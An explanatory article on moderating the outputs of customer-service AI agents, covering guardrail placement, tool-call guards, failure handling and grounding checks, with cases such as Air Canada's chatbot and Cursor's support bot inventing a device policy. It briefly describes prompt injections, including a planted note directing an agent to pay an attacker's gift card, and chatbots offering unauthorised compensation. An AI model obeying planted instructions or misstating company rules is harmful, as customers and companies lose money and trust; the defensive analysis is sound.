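# Output moderation of customer-facing AI agents in early enterprise deployment

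## What is output moderation, and why does a new agent need more of it?

Output moderation means checking what an AI system produces before it reaches the people it affects, or soon enough afterwards to repair the damage. In customer service, that system may be an agent, which is a language model that talks with customers and can call tools to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Sooner or later, an agent will promise something its company never agreed to, disclose one customer's data to another, or refund the wrong order. Automatic checks and human reviewers between the agent and the customer can stop some of these errors. Heavy use of them is most justified just after launch, when nobody yet knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

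An output is anything the agent produces that can affect the customer or the company, such as a message or a tool call that moves money. A guardrail is an automatic check, outside the agent's model, that can pass, change or stop an output. The review queue is the list of outputs waiting for a person to approve, correct or reject them. Coverage is the share of outputs that receive a given check before they take effect. A company can moderate more heavily by raising coverage or by setting its guardrails to stop outputs on weaker evidence of a problem.

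An online retailer might have a refund agent that sends 10,000 replies a day. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order and drafts a reply promising a £40 refund. A guardrail can compare that sum with the price in the order record and release the reply if the two match. If they differ, it can correct the figure, stop the reply, or put it in the review queue for an employee.

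Output moderation is separate from training the model. The developer of a language model trains it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and good training makes bad replies rarer. But training does not intercept an individual reply before it reaches a customer. The developer also normally hasn't seen the retailer's returns policy, which may have changed recently.

Filtering what customers type is another safeguard, and it works well enough when the trouble starts with the customer. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts how, in January 2024, a frustrated customer asked the chatbot of DPD, a British parcel firm, for a poem criticising the company, and then asked it to swear. It did both. An input filter could catch requests like these, but it can't catch a wrong answer to a polite customer's sensible question, which should worry a refund desk most.

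An incident reported in Mint shows another reason to check the output itself. Early in 2026, Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked to shoppers about its "mother". Comments from a Woolworths spokesperson suggest that the lines came from scripts written years earlier, which the system probably triggered when a shopper typed something resembling a birthdate. If so, training the language model would not have removed them, whereas a check on outgoing messages applies to text from any part of the system.

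### What a company cannot know at launch

The most obvious unknown is the error rate. A company should test its agent before launch, but a small test reveals little about rare errors. Suppose one reply in a hundred is bad and errors are independent. A test of 200 replies, as many as the retailer sends in half an hour, will contain no bad replies about 13% of the time (0.99^200).

A longer test does not fully solve this, because staff write the questions they expect customers to ask. Customers also send messages the staff did not expect, such as one that combines a late parcel, a gift card and a change of address, or one about a fault the company has not yet discovered. The error rate measured on the staff's questions may therefore differ from the rate with customers.

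A new agent may also not know the company's own rules, many of which nobody has written down. An experienced clerk at the retailer may have learned from colleagues that the shop accepts late returns in the first week of January, or that nobody should promise a delivery date while the courier is on strike. The agent has only the documents and instructions its company gave it, and when these don't cover a question, a language model will often produce a plausible answer anyway.

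Heavy moderation at launch limits the harm from these gaps and helps to close them. Each reply that an employee reviews helps measure the error rate on real questions, and each correction may reveal a rule that somebody should have written down. But checks also delay replies, block good ones and take up staff time from the first day. How much moderation a company should use depends partly on how much harm one bad reply can do.

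### Three failures, and what might have caught them

The best-documented case is a small one involving Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within the week. But the chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, where the airline ruled out requests made after the journey. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

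Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

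This was a small-claims decision, so its implications are limited. Air Canada also lost its argument based on its contract terms because it never filed the relevant ones, so a better-prepared company might do better. The airline did not disclose what kind of chatbot it ran, and it may have been a scripted system with no language model. The type of chatbot hardly matters for output moderation, because the wrong reply linked to the page that contradicted it, and a guardrail that compared each reply with its linked policy page could have caught the error before Moffatt read it.

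A comparison of that sort might have found nothing in the next case. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI-powered code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched machines, and at least one wrote to customer support. A bot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. No such policy existed. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, calls the reply a "hallucination", the usual word for false information that a model presents as fact.

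The real cause was a software fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report by The Register, identifies it as a race condition (a bug whose result depends on which of two operations finishes first) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, apologised publicly and said the company had refunded the developer who reported the problem and was now labelling AI replies to support emails. The total cost is unknown, and Goldman reports a wave of cancellations but gives no count.

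A guardrail that looks for conflicts between a reply and the company's documents might well have passed Sam's email, since companies rarely write down the policies they don't have. To stop it, the guardrail would have had to block any statement of policy that no document supports. An employee reading the draft might also have caught the error, if she knew the login rules well enough not to find "Sam" convincing. But the company was still investigating the fault, so even a careful reviewer could only have withheld the email and could not have supplied the right explanation.

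In 2026, a BMW Toronto chatbot named "Quinn" texted Zack Giacomelli an offer of C$27,162.79 after he asked about selling back his 2021 BMW X3. The offer matched what he owed on his loan to the cent. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026), citing the Canadian broadcaster CBC, reports that the dealer soon called to revoke it. According to The Drive, the sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's price.

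The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it, which cost the dealership $7,000, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. Only human employees may now present buyback offers. This is a sensible rule that a company could have written before launch if it had anticipated the problem.

An employee did spot the problem with Quinn's offer, but only after the chatbot had sent it and booked the appointment to complete the sale, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). By then the dealer had to either overpay or withdraw the offer. A guardrail that held every message containing a purchase price until an employee approved the figure would have given the same person a chance to catch the error before the offer went out. Checking the price against the dealer's records would have been weaker protection, because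 an employee may already have entered the wrong number there.

### How common are such failures?

These cases, which became public through a tribunal, an online forum and a broadcaster, show what one bad reply can do but not how many agents go wrong. The largest recent attempt to measure that is Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a survey of 2,527 enterprise decision-makers in ten countries and six industries. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses, calls the study independent, but ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* notes that Sinch commissioned it, and Carey (2026) describes it as vendor research in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*.

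In the survey, 62% of organisations had an AI agent live on a customer channel. Of those, 74% had rolled one back or shut one down because of a "governance failure", the survey's term. That is roughly 46% of the sample, so headlines about three-quarters of all companies overstate the finding.

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) lists the reasons for rollbacks as leaks of personal or customer data (31%), hallucination or brand risk (about 21%) and lack of auditability (17%), meaning that the company could not reconstruct what had happened. These percentages must be shares of everyone who answered, because together with "other reason", "no" and "don't know" they add up to 100%, although the accompanying text treats them as shares of the organisations that had a rollback. Leaks therefore account for about 41% of the rollbacks.

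The finding that attracted most attention was that organisations describing their guardrails as fully mature had a rollback rate of 81%, seven points above the average. Sinch thinks the most likely explanation is that companies with better monitoring see failures that others miss. This may well be true, but testing it would require a count of the failures nobody noticed, which a survey of managers cannot provide.

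Other explanations fit just as well. The question was whether the organisation had *ever* rolled back an agent, and a company with more agents, or older ones, has had more chances to do so. Sinch found that in financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the odds that an organisation was at the most advanced stage of deployment. But that industry's rollback rate was 69%, below the average, so wider deployment cannot be the only explanation. The causation could also be reversed, since a company that has just had to withdraw an agent has a strong reason to build better guardrails.

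The seven-point gap is also smaller than the differences between regions, industries and job roles. Rollback rates ran from 63% in North America to 83% in the Asia-Pacific region, and from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders did (77% compared with 69%). If mature guardrails are more common among respondents in some regions or job roles, the gap could appear even if the guardrails had no effect on rollbacks.

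The correlation therefore does not show whether guardrails cause failures or prevent them. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, also concludes in ITPro that engineering teams spend most of their time on safety systems, and that their communications infrastructure should provide much of what they are building. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

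Rollbacks are a poor measure of harm because a company that withdraws its agent after one leaked address counts the same as a company that withdraws it after a thousand bad promises. Measuring what a guardrail does for a company requires tracking individual replies.

### What a fairly good check does to 10,000 replies

Suppose 1% of the refund agent's replies are bad, meaning the retailer would have stopped them if someone had read them first. That makes 100 bad replies and 9,900 good ones a day. The retailer installs a guardrail that catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly stops 3.6% of the good ones. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

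| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 356 | 9,544 | 9,900 |
| All replies | 446 | 9,554 | 10,000 |

The *miss rate*, which some papers call the false-approved rate, is the share of unacceptable outputs that a check lets through. A check that lets through 10 of 100 unacceptable outputs has a miss rate of 10%. The *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that a check stops. If the same check stops 356 of 9,900 acceptable outputs, its false-block rate is 3.6%. *Precision* is the share of stopped outputs that are unacceptable. Here that is 90 of 446, or 20%.

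So only one flag in five is right. The guardrail catches 90 of the 100 bad replies, but it also wrongly blocks 3.6% of the 9,900 good ones, which is about 356. People tend to find the low share of correct flags surprising because a false-block rate of 3.6% sounds low. Statisticians call the share of bad replies in the traffic the base rate, and neglecting it is one of the most common mistakes in reading the results of any test.

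Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The guardrail makes the right decision on 9,634 of the 10,000 replies, or 96.3%, but one that released every reply would be right 99% of the time without stopping any bad ones.

If *b* is the share of bad replies, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The formula also shows that reducing false blocks would improve precision more than reducing misses. If the retailer's guardrail caught every bad reply, so that *m* fell to zero, it would stop ten more bad replies a day, but precision would rise only from 20% to 22%. For half of the flags to be right at the original miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall from 3.6% to about 0.9%.

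The harm from the 356 wrongly stopped replies depends on what happens to them. Customers may never notice if an employee releases each reply within two minutes. But if the agent tells them it cannot help, the retailer has turned away 356 people with legitimate questions to stop 90 bad replies.

All of this took *b* as known, and at launch it is not. The same guardrail gives very different results on a better or a worse agent:

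| Share of replies that are bad | Bad replies stopped | Good replies stopped | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 360 | 369 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 356 | 446 | 20% |
| 5% | 450 | 342 | 792 | 57% |

A tenfold increase in an agent's error rate, from 0.1% to 1%, raises the number of daily flags only from 369 to 446. A busy Monday could cause the same increase, so a retailer that only counts flags will have trouble telling a very good agent from a mediocre one. It also needs staff to read and judge the flagged replies, which could number 446 a day.

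## At which points can an agent's output be stopped?

A check can stop an agent's output only before that output takes effect. A retailer's refund agent produces several outputs before its reply reaches the customer, and the most expensive may be a tool call the customer never sees. The retailer therefore has to decide where to put its guardrails as well as how strict to make them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A company can program the harness to hold an action until a guardrail or an employee approves it.

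### One refund request, step by step

The message from the customer with the cracked kettle reaches the model, which produces a call to look up her order. The harness runs the look-up and returns the order record. The model then produces a second call, for a £40 refund, and the harness passes it to the payment system, which pays the money and returns a confirmation. Finally, the model drafts a reply and the harness sends it.

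A check placed later in this sequence has more information but can prevent less:

| Point | Information available to a check | What the check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer message | The request alone | Everything, but nobody knows yet what the agent will do |
| Model step | The model's written reasoning, if the company can read it | Every action, though the next call may not match the reasoning |
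| Tool call | The exact tool, order number, amount and payment card | The refund |
| Tool result | The order record or payment confirmation | Leaks of that data into the reply, but not the call that fetched it |
| Drafted reply | The full text, and every tool call so far | A false promise or a leak, but not the refund |
| Sent reply | All of this, plus the customer's reaction | Further damage only |

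The details of the refund become certain only at the tool call, which is also the last point at which a check can stop the refund.

### Why a check on the final reply is too late

Suppose the customer bought a £40 kettle and a £400 coffee machine, and the agent refunds the coffee machine instead of the kettle by mistake. If the drafted reply mentions £400, a guardrail may detect the mismatch and block the reply, but the payment system has already sent the money. The customer receives £400 without an explanation, and if she writes again to ask about the kettle, the agent may refund that too.

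The agent might instead draft a polite reply that is consistent with the returns policy but falsely states that the shop has refunded her kettle. A guardrail that compares the reply only with the policy would pass it. To find the error, the guardrail would also have to check the tool call.

Checking only tool calls misses false statements in an agent's replies. Air Canada's chatbot made no payments, but its false statement cost the airline money. A refund agent needs action checks for its tool calls and message checks for its replies. τ²-bench tests agents on both actions and replies as they serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that an agent passes a task only if the final state of the database and its statements to the customer are both correct.

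A company also can't assume that its older systems will reject an agent's bad tool calls. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy in τ²-bench contains two warnings that the booking system does not check whether cancellations meet its rules. A retailer's payment system may have the same weakness if its designers expected only trained clerks to use it.

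### Which actions need which check?

Checking every action equally would waste effort on order look-ups and give too little attention to large refunds. The right treatment depends on whether the retailer can undo the action, how much it could lose, and whether anyone other than the customer could suffer. For the refund agent, a sensible starting point might be:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Possible loss | Effect on others | Treatment |
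|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Nothing to undo | None | None | Automatic pass |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | Rarely worth trying | Small | None | Deterministic rule |
| Explain the returns policy | Only if a correction arrives in time | Varies | Usually none | Model check |
| Refund more than £50, or to another card | With difficulty | Large | The real cardholder may lose out | Human approval |
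| Send a parcel to a new address | Not after delivery | The value of the parcel | The real account holder may lose out | Human approval |

A deterministic rule is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same facts. It can confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that the refund does not exceed the price paid, and that the shop has not already refunded the order. A model check uses a language model to judge the output. It makes sense for questions that a database field can't answer, such as whether the customer agreed to take store credit.

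These treatments work better together. The deterministic rule should check a £300 refund before an employee sees it, because there is little point asking someone to approve a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The rule also has to cover earlier transactions. Otherwise the agent could send twenty £40 refunds to one account, each below the limit, for a total of £800.

The automatic pass for look-ups is also conditional. If the agent opens another customer's order, nothing in the database changes, but that customer's address enters the model's input and could appear in the reply. A simple check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation prevents this.

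Messages can be as hard to undo as payments, as the Toronto car dealer found when it tried to revoke its chatbot's offer.

### How agent frameworks expose these points

A synchronous check must finish before the harness releases the output. An asynchronous check runs during or after release, so it adds no delay but may find a problem too late to stop the output. The difference is easy to miss because a developer can switch between them with a single setting.

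The OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, has separate guardrails for the customer's input, the final output and each tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools when the guardrail detects a problem. At the retailer, the guardrail could flag a fraudulent request just after the agent had paid the refund. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait until the guardrail has finished.

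A check can run in parallel with the model and still stop a response before it reaches the customer. The enterprise AI company Writer offers a "during-call" check that runs alongside the model and holds the response until both have finished. If the check finishes first, it adds almost no delay. It reads only the input, so a company needs another check to find errors in the response.

OpenAI's tool guardrails run before and after a tool call. Before the call, a guardrail can allow it, reject it with a message so that the agent can try something else, or end the run. After the call, a guardrail can replace the tool's result, for example to keep a stranger's address from the model, but it cannot reverse an action the tool has already taken, such as a payment.

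These guardrails leave gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. If a retailer's general agent consults a refund agent and then writes the reply itself, an output guardrail on the refund agent will not run. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, but its tool guardrails cover only the function tools that developers define, not the tools that OpenAI hosts.

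An agent's run can pause before a tool call until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. The company's application stores the state of the paused run, and the same run continues after the decision. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, does this through the function "interrupt". In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer lists the tools that need review and can add a condition, such as pausing only for refunds above £50. An employee can then approve the call, edit it, reject it with a reason, or respond in place of the tool.

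LangChain warns developers not to use that last option to deny an action, because the model receives the response as a successful tool result. If an employee at a refund desk types "too late to return this" in the wrong box, the agent may treat the refund as complete.

### How well do guards for tool calls work?

These frameworks provide places to put a check, but the company still has to supply a good one. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to judge tool calls before they run. The model reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. It also judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call results from a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads.

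The researchers tested the guard on 7,188 tool calls from three sets of agent runs. AgentHarm contains malicious requests, while ASB and AgentDojo contain prompt injections in settings that include online shopping and banking. If controversial calls count as unsafe, the published accuracy, recall and sample sizes imply these error rates:

| Test set | Tool calls | Share unsafe | Miss rate | False-block rate |
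|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 731 | 72% | 3% | 46% |
| ASB | 5,237 | 48% | 6% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 1,220 | 29% | 11% | 7% |

The guard blocked far fewer safe calls than a general-purpose model did. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also blocked about 62% of the safe ones. The guard's error rates also depended on the cut-off. When Mou and colleagues let through the calls that their guard rated controversial, its false-block rate on AgentDojo fell to about 1%, but its miss rate rose to 47%.

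All three test sets contain a far higher share of bad calls than a shop should expect. If 10 of every 1,000 refund calls were bad and the guard performed as it did on AgentDojo, it would stop 9 bad calls and 73 good ones. About one stop in nine would be correct, compared with five in six on AgentDojo.

Guards also differ in what they look for. ToolSafe's results are relevant to a retailer because some customers will try to cheat a refund agent, and some may plant instructions in a returns note. But nobody attacked Cursor's support bot or the car dealer's chatbot. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) argues that the typical failure in customer service is a missed step, such as a refund without an identity check, and that guards built to stop attackers are not designed to find it.

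Their own guard is a second language model that reads the company's policy and the whole conversation before any call that would change a record. They ran each τ²-bench task four times and measured the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded every time. On the airline tasks, the guard raised this share from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 114 retail tasks, which are closer to the refund agent's work, the share rose only from 59.6% to 60.5%, a difference of one task.

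The guard needed access to the conversation. Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version of the guard and ran the airline tasks that required a change to a booking. The agent completed none of the 104 runs, compared with 26% when the guard could read the conversation. A refund call looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it, so a guard that reads only the call cannot tell the difference. This is a reason for caution about products whose guardrails read less of the conversation, such as Writer's no-code chat apps, where they read only the last message.

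Fixed rules are more dependable where a company can state its policy precisely. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) turns the parts of the τ²-bench policies that software can enforce into 45 rules and checks every tool call against them. In one retail example, a planted note told the agent to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The guard denied the call because the card was not on the account and the customer had not confirmed the exchange. The agent then asked the customer, and the guard allowed the corrected call.

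Five compact open models made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 simulated conversations without the guard, and none with it. That result is expected because the software is designed to make such calls impossible, and it doesn't account for rules that the researchers forgot to write. The guard's effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% with it, and 70.9% when it explained its denials.

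Neither guard solves the Air Canada problem. PolicyGuard does not check a reply that promises a refund without calling the refund tool. When Sankar and colleagues tested attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself, the attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the guard and 41.0% without it. A retailer with an excellent guard on its refund tool still has to check what its agent promises.

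### What should happen after a failed check?

The simplest response is to block the output and do nothing else. The customer may then get no reply, and the agent may try again. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, one model that received denials without explanation made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When the denials included the broken rule and a hint, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719.

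Explaining to the agent why a call is unsafe also helps it finish legitimate work. Mou and colleagues compared a system that ended the run after an unsafe call with one that gave the guard's analysis to the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, about 1% of attacks succeeded under either system, but the agent completed 43% of the legitimate tasks under the system that gave it the analysis and 21% under the one that ended the run.

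The harness can also ask the model to regenerate a reply. This makes the customer wait longer, and the new version may pass the check without being right. Kang and colleagues found signs of the second problem with ToolGuard, an earlier guard that examines a call's arguments and returns a standard error. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of completed changes that skipped a required look-up was 15% without a guard, 36% with ToolGuard, and 4% with PolicyGuard's specific explanations. A retailer should check every regenerated reply and limit the number of attempts.

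Redaction removes only the offending part, which suits a reply that contains another customer's phone number. It's a poor way to fix a wrong promise, because the remaining text may be confusing or still false. If a guardrail deletes the address from a message about where to leave a parcel, the customer can't follow the instructions.

A fixed reply, which the company writes in advance, is fast and predictable but rarely answers the customer's question. It also has to be true whatever the agent has already done. "We could not process your refund" would be false if the payment system had just processed the refund, so the harness should check the tool results before choosing a reply.

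The harness can also escalate the conversation to an employee, who can resolve cases that no rule covers. This takes staff time, and people who approve a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. The employee also needs the list of completed tool calls, or she may refund the kettle a second time.

### What if the check itself breaks?

A guardrail can crash, time out or lose access to the order database. The harness then either releases outputs without the check (failing open) or stops them until the check works again (failing closed).

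Suppose the retailer's message guardrail goes down for an hour, during which the agent drafts about 417 replies, about four of them bad. Failing open would release the bad replies, while failing closed would block them along with about 413 good ones. The retailer might reasonably fail open for routine questions and review the replies afterwards. It should fail closed for large refunds, because a customer can usually wait an hour for £300 and the retailer may never recover a wrong payment. OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out, although its advice is for cybersecurity work rather than customer service.

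Failing closed takes some care to program. A rule might allow a refund if the database contains no earlier refund for the order. If the database is unavailable, carelessly written code will find no earlier refund and approve the payment. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing data as an error and denying the call. Their system therefore also stops calls when the software that supplies facts to the guard is faulty, which accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped, or about 4%.

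A human approval step can also fail open. When a LangGraph agent resumes after a review, it rechecks the condition that made it pause, and LangChain warns that if the condition no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if a retailer pauses refunds only outside office hours, an employee could arrive at nine and reject a suspicious refund from the night before, and the agent would still pay it because the office is now open.

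The payment system may also fail halfway, so nobody knows whether the customer has her money. An agent that tries again could pay her twice. Sankar and colleagues' guard records each approved call before it runs and does not automatically repeat one whose outcome is unknown. The customer may wait longer for her £40, but the retailer can check with the bank before paying again.

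## How does an automatic check judge a reply?

An automatic check needs something to compare a reply with and a rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose the refund agent has paid for the cracked kettle and drafts this message: "I've refunded £40 to your Visa card, and it should arrive within five working days. You can keep the kettle. Our two-year guarantee will cover your next one." The payment is real and the five days are right. But the retailer asks customers to send back faulty appliances, and it has never offered a two-year guarantee. Whether a guardrail finds these errors depends largely on which kind of check it uses:

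| Kind of check | What it reads | Decision rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or schema | The characters or fields of the output | Stop a forbidden pattern or a wrong format | Passes a well-formed falsehood |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical summaries of the reply and of reference texts | Stop a reply that is too far from approved texts or too close to forbidden ones | Passes a false sentence on the right topic |
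| Small trained classifier | The reply, sometimes with a source text | Stop a reply whose score crosses a threshold | Loses accuracy on text unlike its training examples |
| Language model with a written policy | The policy, the reply and often the conversation | Stop a reply that the model judges to break the policy | Overlooks a rule, or applies its training instead of the policy |

### Patterns and similarity scores

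A pattern is a template that ordinary code can search for, such as 16 digits in a row, which may be a card number. A schema specifies the fields an output must contain and the format of each. Checking either takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same output. *MAS-Guard* (2026) puts both into a contract for each agent, which lists accepted message formats, prohibited content such as personal data, and permitted or forbidden topics. Ordinary code can enforce the formats, but the topic rules need a check that can interpret language, because the same topic can be discussed in many different words.

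A schema can also accept a wrong value in the right field. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large conversational assistant that draws on named fields in the customer's record. Its check rejects any field outside an agreed set but can miss a wrong value in an allowed field. At the retailer, a similar check would accept a refund of £400 as readily as one of £40.

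Code can find the wrong amount only by comparing it with the order. *interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into code of this kind. In one example, the code checks that a refund goes back to the original payment source. An instruction such as "prioritise customer satisfaction" is much harder to turn into code.

Embedding similarity is more flexible. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A check can compare the embedding of a reply with that of the returns policy and stop the reply if the two are far apart. This should catch a reply about football. But the reply "you can keep the kettle" is about the same subject as a rule that customers must send kettles back, so their embeddings may be very similar.

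Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined embedding similarity with two related scores and set the threshold to catch about 95% of false answers. When the false answers were answers to other questions, the check flagged none of the good ones. When they were subtle errors by ChatGPT, it flagged every good answer too, and a newer embedding model from OpenAI did no better.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 7% of the good answers on the same data but caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same share of false answers would still flag about 78% of the good ones. This is one researcher's work on errors by older models, so the exact rates may not hold for a current agent. The reason embeddings fail should still apply, because a false promise about refunds is on the same topic as a true one.

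### Why do general harm categories miss a false promise?

A small classifier learns from labelled examples how to judge a reply. Many ready-made guardrails are classifiers trained to find violence, hate speech, self-harm and similar content. Air Canada's chatbot gave a polite, relevant reply that contained none of these but was false. No classifier could tell that it was false from the reply alone, because the same words could have been true if another airline had sent them.

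This is a serious gap because most chatbot errors seem to involve company rules. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots and found 174 errors, 170 of them in cases where a company policy applied. Some of those 170 may have been refusals to give customers something the policy allowed, so the count does not show how many replies promised too much.

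An agent can also complete its task while misstating the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines GPT-5 runs that received full marks even though a language-model judge found violations in them. Of 32 such cases, 30 were real violations, including offers of unauthorised compensation and claims of benefits that the policy text did not support.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) compares guardrail models on 543 test dialogues with company rules like "do not give discounts". It reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, with recall, the share of violations a model catches. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, scored 84.2 on a standard harm test and 13.1 on the company rules. WildGuard, another harm classifier, scored 86.0 and 20.9. On the company rules, GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 and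 the researchers' own model, also called DynaGuard, scored 73.1.

DynaGuard's three-point lead over GPT-4o-mini means little, because the same team wrote the test and trained DynaGuard on similar material, though with different rules. Llama Guard's 57-point deficit is harder to dismiss, because Hoover and colleagues gave it the company rules under a custom category called "Policy Violations" and it still could not apply them.

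A classifier trained to compare a reply with a source text works better, but not equally well on every task. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an AI system for research groups, uses a small classifier called MiniCheck to judge whether a passage supports a statement. In a validation with 120 responses, MiniCheck scored an AUROC of 0.950 on question answering. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the other two tasks in the collection, MiniCheck scored only 0.708 and 0.723. One of these tasks was turning structured data into text, which is much of what a refund agent does when it describes an order.

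### What goes wrong when a model reads the policy?

A language model that checks replies can be given the retailer's policy with each one, so the retailer can change a rule without training a new classifier. But the model may not follow the new rule. *SingGuard* (2026) tests models on policies that forbid something their usual safety categories permit. The models enforced these restrictions in only 38% to 57% of cases. When a policy permitted something they would normally flag, they were correct in 68% to 76% of cases.

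Most of a retailer's rules restrict text that looks harmless. For example, the retailer may have good reason to forbid "your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" during a courier strike.

Replies are also harder to judge against a long policy. Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, fell as the number of rules rose from one to more than 40. To get reliable labels for their own training data, they had a language model judge one rule at a time.

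The customer's question may also involve several rules. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, chatbots made errors in 9.4% of cases with one applicable policy and 29.0% of cases with several. The researchers then built a controlled test with 30 invented companies, in which five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved one rule, but on 16% to 49% of requests that combined the same rules.

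Chatbots made these errors while writing replies, but a guardrail that reads 30 rules has to work out the same combination before it can judge a reply. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their own evaluation by listing what a correct reply to each question must include and leave out. A retailer could do the same for its most common questions, such as whether a customer can return a faulty gift late.

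A policy check may also leave out factual accuracy. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which presents a system for voice agents, instructs the judge in its policy audit not to penalise an invented price or a false claim that an action succeeded, unless the policy explicitly forbids them. A separate grounding audit covers those errors. This division is reasonable as long as a company that buys only the policy check doesn't assume it also covers factual accuracy.

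### How does a grounding check work?

A grounding check tests whether the company's documents and records support each claim in a reply. A language model first splits the reply into claims that make sense alone. The check then finds the text or account record that governs each claim and compares the two. For the kettle message, the results would be:

| Claim | Governing source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
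| The shop has refunded £40 to this customer's Visa card | Payment confirmation | Supported |
| The money should arrive within five working days | Refund policy | Supported |
| The customer can keep the faulty kettle | Returns policy | Contradicted |
| The shop offers a two-year guarantee | None found | Unsupported |

Finally, the check combines the verdicts. If the rule requires support for every claim, the check stops the message, even though half of the claims are true.

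When a claim contradicts a company document, as in the Air Canada case, the document gives the correct rule. An unsupported claim is harder to judge, because it may be invented, like Cursor's device limit, or it may be true but missing from the company's documents.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model splits the reply into claims without seeing the source, so that the source does not influence their wording. The model must keep details such as "not", amounts and dates, because dropping one can turn a false claim into a true one. The system then compares each claim with overlapping 25-sentence sections of the source and records whether any section supports or contradicts it.

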